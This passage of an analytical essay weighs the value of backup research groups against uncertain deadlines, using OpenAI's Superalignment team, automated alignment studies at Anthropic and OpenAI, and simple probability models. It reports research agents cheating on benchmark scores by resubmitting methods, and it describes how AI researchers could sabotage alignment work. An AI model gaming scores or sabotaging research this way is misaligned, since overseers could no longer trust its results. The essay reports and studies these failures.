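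A checkpoint lets the second group stop if the first no longer needs it, as Nelson's Air Force would have done with its extra prototypes. Suppose V is 100, each group has a 0.6 chance of finishing on time, and the second group costs 20. If the second group works to the end regardless, it adds 24, for a net value of 4. Now suppose that halfway through, the first group is equally likely to turn out to be on track, with a 0.9 chance of finishing, or in trouble, with a 0.3 chance.

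If the first group is on track, finishing the second report would cost another 10 and add only 6, so the second group should stop. If the first group is in trouble, finishing would add 42. Stopping in the first case and continuing in the second raises the expected net value from 4 to 6. This gain depends on the first group reporting its progress honestly, which is hard if its funder might cut it off for admitting a delay. An outside reader could instead assess progress from both drafts.

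The groups must also agree in advance which of them will stop, or both might stop. The Safety Report's team and the UN panel had no such agreement, and one would have been hard to reach. Each had its own mandate, and neither could tell its sponsors that the other would do the job.

The last method is to name a successor. Pouget and colleagues advised keeping the UK-led process going until a replacement was established, and it did continue. But continuing an old process during a transition is easier than taking over someone else's unfinished report. A successor needs the first group's notes, permission to use its data and enough time to write. For a two-month consultation, the groups might set the handover for the end of the first month and agree that the successor will deliver only a short version.

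Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests borrowing related tools from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, including commitments made in advance, shared protocols and permanent places to coordinate. His subject is how companies and governments respond when efforts to prevent an AI accident fail, so applying his ideas to late reports is an extension. He attributes the lack of such tools to the fact that a few organizations bear the cost of being prepared while everyone shares the benefits, which is also true of late reports. A small research group is unlikely to keep two analysts free for a month in case a rival needs help, unless the funder that wants the report on time pays for them.

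## OpenAI's Superalignment team: a four-year target and an unknown deadline

The two international reports were each timed for a meeting. Research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people also has a deadline, because a safety method does little good if it arrives after the system that needs it, but nobody knows the date. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a target of four years for a new team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI (making it follow human intent). The company disbanded the team ten months later.

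OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. Its training methods relied on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment work as a person, then use vast computing power to scale up its work. To do this, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to assess, using other AI systems to help judge the results. It also planned to automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of it inside the model. As a final test, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them.

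OpenAI's target included convincing machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved, so a sound method that few experts trusted wouldn't have met the target. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the four years.

### Ten months of a four-year plan

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its supervisor but below its own full ability.

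The team could not get enough computing power for its more ambitious ideas. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for chips even though it never received close to the promised 20%. The team instead drew on an ordinary budget that the company revised every quarter.

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever then stopped directing the team, and nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five sources said the chip shortage got worse after that, but another said it had existed from the start, which would make the boardroom fight a less important cause. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned,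 and the company reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff.

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach that gave more weight to testing models under development than to theories about how to make future models safe.

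The original promise was vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have started slowly and still kept the promise, but it disbanded the team before the fourth year.

A team can miss its deadline because of budgets, leadership or company priorities, however hard or easy the research is. If a team has a 15% chance each year of losing its leaders or its resources, it has only a 52% chance of lasting four years. That would be its chance of finishing on time even if it were certain to succeed given four years of work.

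Leike said most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That probably made the new team stronger but left fewer people elsewhere in the company to continue the work. A second team at OpenAI could have tried different methods, though it would have had to ask the same executives for chips.

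### The work moves to other organizations

Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. Anthropic later returned to the problem of weak supervisors, using AI agents as the researchers. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential.

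Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days working on methods from earlier research. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on new math tasks and 0.47 on coding. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

Google DeepMind's researchers worked on narrower failures. In 2025 they published a method called consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to a prompt with or without added flattery or a jailbreak (text designed to get around its safeguards). Later research found that the training can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. A second group working on such failures can therefore be a useful check even after the first has produced a method.

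Some of the work at the UK AI Security Institute concerned whether anyone could trust automated alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways such research could fail: the AIs doing the research might sabotage it, people and AI together might find no solution, or the results might look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. Developers who know they have no solution can at least delay the next model, but unnoticed errors may lead them to go ahead with it.

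### Anthropic's August 2026 study

The automated researcher that OpenAI planned in 2023 would work on superintelligence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a much easier version of the idea at Anthropic. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and leaks of private information.

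Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

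They scored each method by how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score it closed. Depending on the failure, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and almost always reduced the bad behavior in longer simulated conversations.

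For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

The human researchers were at a disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts per failure, so luck probably raised it somewhat. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the comparison. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, against 20% for the average human proposal, but Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

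In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. This test is closer to OpenAI's original plan, in which AI would help align its successors. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only these ten failures.

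All these tasks came with a way to measure progress. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, and one that appears only after days of work could take many long experiments to detect. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported as main results came from cheating, but a more capable agent might hide it better.

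### How different are parallel AI researchers?

The agents often converged on the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In Anthropic's April study, agents with the same starting point also settled on similar ideas, and they made much less progress than agents with different starting points. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents different human ideas to start from, performance didn't improve. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much variety helps.

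Sharing results probably helps. The August agents could read each other's findings and reuse each other's code through a forum. When the researchers removed it, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%, though each figure comes from only one run. A shared forum saves agents from repeating failed experiments, but it also makes their results less useful as a check on each other.

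Human teams that rely on the same AI to design and review their experiments may make the same mistakes. A second group that uses another company's model, or has people check the most important steps, would be a better backup.

Some duplication already exists. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented another agent that automatically fixes safety failures, including sycophancy and political bias. Like the August study, it came out of Anthropic's fellowship program. Either project could have delivered a tool for reducing sycophancy if the other had stalled, but only A3 covered political bias. A problem with the program could have delayed both.

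### OpenAI's new target

In October 2025, Altman set new target dates for automated research at OpenAI, with an intern-level research assistant due by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had met the first target. Its automated intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

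The new target date falls eight months after the Superalignment team's four years would have ended, and the target is a tool, an automated AI researcher, rather than a solution. OpenAI says such a researcher could also do alignment research, but admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The company also can't assume that safety work will keep up with the models' capabilities.

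OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post reports that by October 2026 the company's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% to 35%. The company also recorded a 77% increase between January and September in the weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment. That eases some of the concern about staffing in 2024, but the figure doesn't show how much computing power those researchers received.

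### A race against an unknown date

The earlier model used a deadline with a fixed date. Now suppose that the date is also uncertain. Each of n groups finishes at rate a, so a group takes 1/a years on average. The deadline arrives at rate h, after an average of 1/h years. The rates stay constant, as in the earlier exponential example. The chance that a group finishes first is then the groups' share of the combined rate:

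Chance that at least one group beats the deadline = na/(na + h)

If each group takes four years on average to finish and the deadline is also four years away on average, one group has a 1/2 chance of finishing in time, two have a 2/3 chance and three have a 3/4 chance. The second group adds 17 percentage points. If the deadline were fixed and each group had an independent 1/2 chance of meeting it, the second would add 25 points.

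The second group adds less because an early deadline can make every group fail at once, even if they have different employers and methods. If the first group misses the deadline, it probably came early, so the second group's chance of success falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the deadline arrives after three months, a second group raises the chance of success by 6 percentage points, from 6% to 12%. It adds about 25 points if the deadline arrives after three years, but 8 if it arrives after ten, when the first group will probably have finished.

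How much the second group adds also depends on how long the work takes compared with the average wait for the deadline.

| Average wait for the deadline, compared with a group's average time | One group | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as long | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| Equally long | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Four times as long | 80% | 89% | 92% |

The second group is worth two-thirds as much as the first when the deadline is likely to come early, though the chance of failure is still high with both. It adds only 9 percentage points when the deadline is likely to come late.

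Adding a group may add less work than it seems to, provided that all groups stop once one succeeds or the deadline arrives. If a group's success and the deadline each take four years on average, one group works for an average of two years, while two groups together do about 2.7 years of work. The second group raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points for two-thirds of a year of extra work, the same gain per year as the first. The gain is smaller if the funder has to pay each group for a fixed term.

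Stopping at the first result is dangerous if that result may be wrong. If 30% of results contain a serious error, two groups that stop at the first result have a 47% chance of producing a sound one before the deadline. The chance rises to 54% if the other group continues whenever the first result is wrong, but someone has to notice the error.

The model can also include the chance that a company disbands its team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. If this also takes four years on average, one group's chance of beating the deadline falls to 33%. Two groups have a 50% chance if the same company would disband them together, and 53% if they are at separate companies. Separate employers add only 3 points here, though they may also bring different ideas.

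The basic model leaves out the minimum time that research usually takes. If nobody can finish in the first two years, a deadline with a four-year average has a 39% chance of arriving within that time, so even an unlimited number of groups would have at most a 61% chance of finishing before the deadline. Shortening the slowest necessary step may help more than adding another group that has to go through the same step.

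### Moving the deadline

Slowing AI development could help as much as adding a second group. If the average wait for the deadline doubled from four years to eight, one group's chance would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The delay would also help every other safety project facing the same deadline. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

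A restriction on one model may not delay the deadline much. OpenAI had paused some training entirely after the Hugging Face incident. When it later tightened security around GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59% in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

Automated researchers could speed up both alignment work and the development of dangerous systems. If they double the rate of both, the chance of solving alignment in time stays the same. A funder should therefore ask whether automated research will help safety more than it helps AI development. Agents may find it easy to raise scores on benchmarks like those in Anthropic's August study, but the missing work is finding failures that nobody has measured yet.

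### Should researchers plan for an early date?

Some people in AI safety argue for focusing on scenarios where very capable AI arrives soon. Their reasons are that fewer people would have time to help, so each person's work could matter more, and that a sudden arrival might be more dangerous. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, questions whether these reasons are enough. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

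Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected effect of an effort if a particular scenario occurs, regardless of how likely that scenario is. Later dates give researchers more time to learn and build organizations. Forethought estimates that resources in effective altruism have historically grown by 10–25% a year, a rate that would increase them two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

Preventing an AI takeover also matters more if the world would otherwise do well. In Forethought's two estimates, a future without a takeover is 29% and 54% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a slower transition might make extreme concentrations of power less likely. On the higher estimate, reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would be worth as much as reducing it by about 1.5 points in 2027. The researchers say their numbers are so rough that they might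 reach the opposite conclusion on another day.

Forethought's advice depends on what people can contribute. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the earlier dates, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, when they could spend large sums more effectively. For work on improving a future without an AI takeover, Forethought tentatively favors even later dates.

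One reply is that plans for an early date are easier to change. If AI progress turns out to be slow, researchers can move to longer projects, but they can't recover lost time if it turns out to be fast. They also know more about today's AI systems than about those of 2045. This is a good argument for putting off work that can wait, but a weaker one for putting off training new researchers or negotiating international agreements, which take years and can't be rushed.

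The deadline mainly affects where a second group would get its staff. If the deadline is likely in 2027, a funder has little time to train people, and taking them from the first group could leave both too weak. A second group then makes sense only if suitable researchers are available and their current work is less important. If the deadline is closer to 2035, the funder can recruit and train a separate team, but should begin well before it needs results.

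### Waiting for cheaper engineering

Waiting makes the most sense for research that requires a lot of programming. AI has made programming faster, so a project that takes months today may take weeks later. Experiments on current models can also become outdated quickly. A researcher might therefore write down the idea now and leave the programming until better agents are available.

Suppose a project consists entirely of engineering and would take 12 months at today's speed, but AI doubles that speed every year. A group that starts now and adopts each improvement would finish in about 9 months. If the group waited a year, the work would take only 5 months, but the group would finish in month 17. Waiting saves 4 months of work but delays the result by 8 months. If the deadline is four years away on average, waiting lowers the chance of finishing in time from 83% to 70%.

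The saving may be worth the delay for a project with modest benefits, especially if the researchers have something more urgent to do. The delay isn't worth it if others need the result to choose their experiments, or if the research would show that an approach is a dead end. Delay also postpones the experience researchers gain by doing the work. Saving most of the effort for a final sprint is also risky because nobody may recognize when to start it.

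Waiting is easier to justify for a second group, because the first is already working. In the four-year example, suppose better AI doubles every group's speed after one year. One group alone has a 60% chance of beating the deadline. A second group that starts now raises the chance to 73% and works for about 13 months on average. If it starts in a year instead, the chance is 68%, but it works for only 6 months on average, partly because the race has already ended in 39% of cases.

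A funder that values the extra 5 points highly should start the second group now. Any other funder could pay a few people to prepare the project, then decide in a year whether to build it. Those people should arrange what better AI won't provide, such as access to models, outside experts to judge the results, and a written schedule for the computing power.
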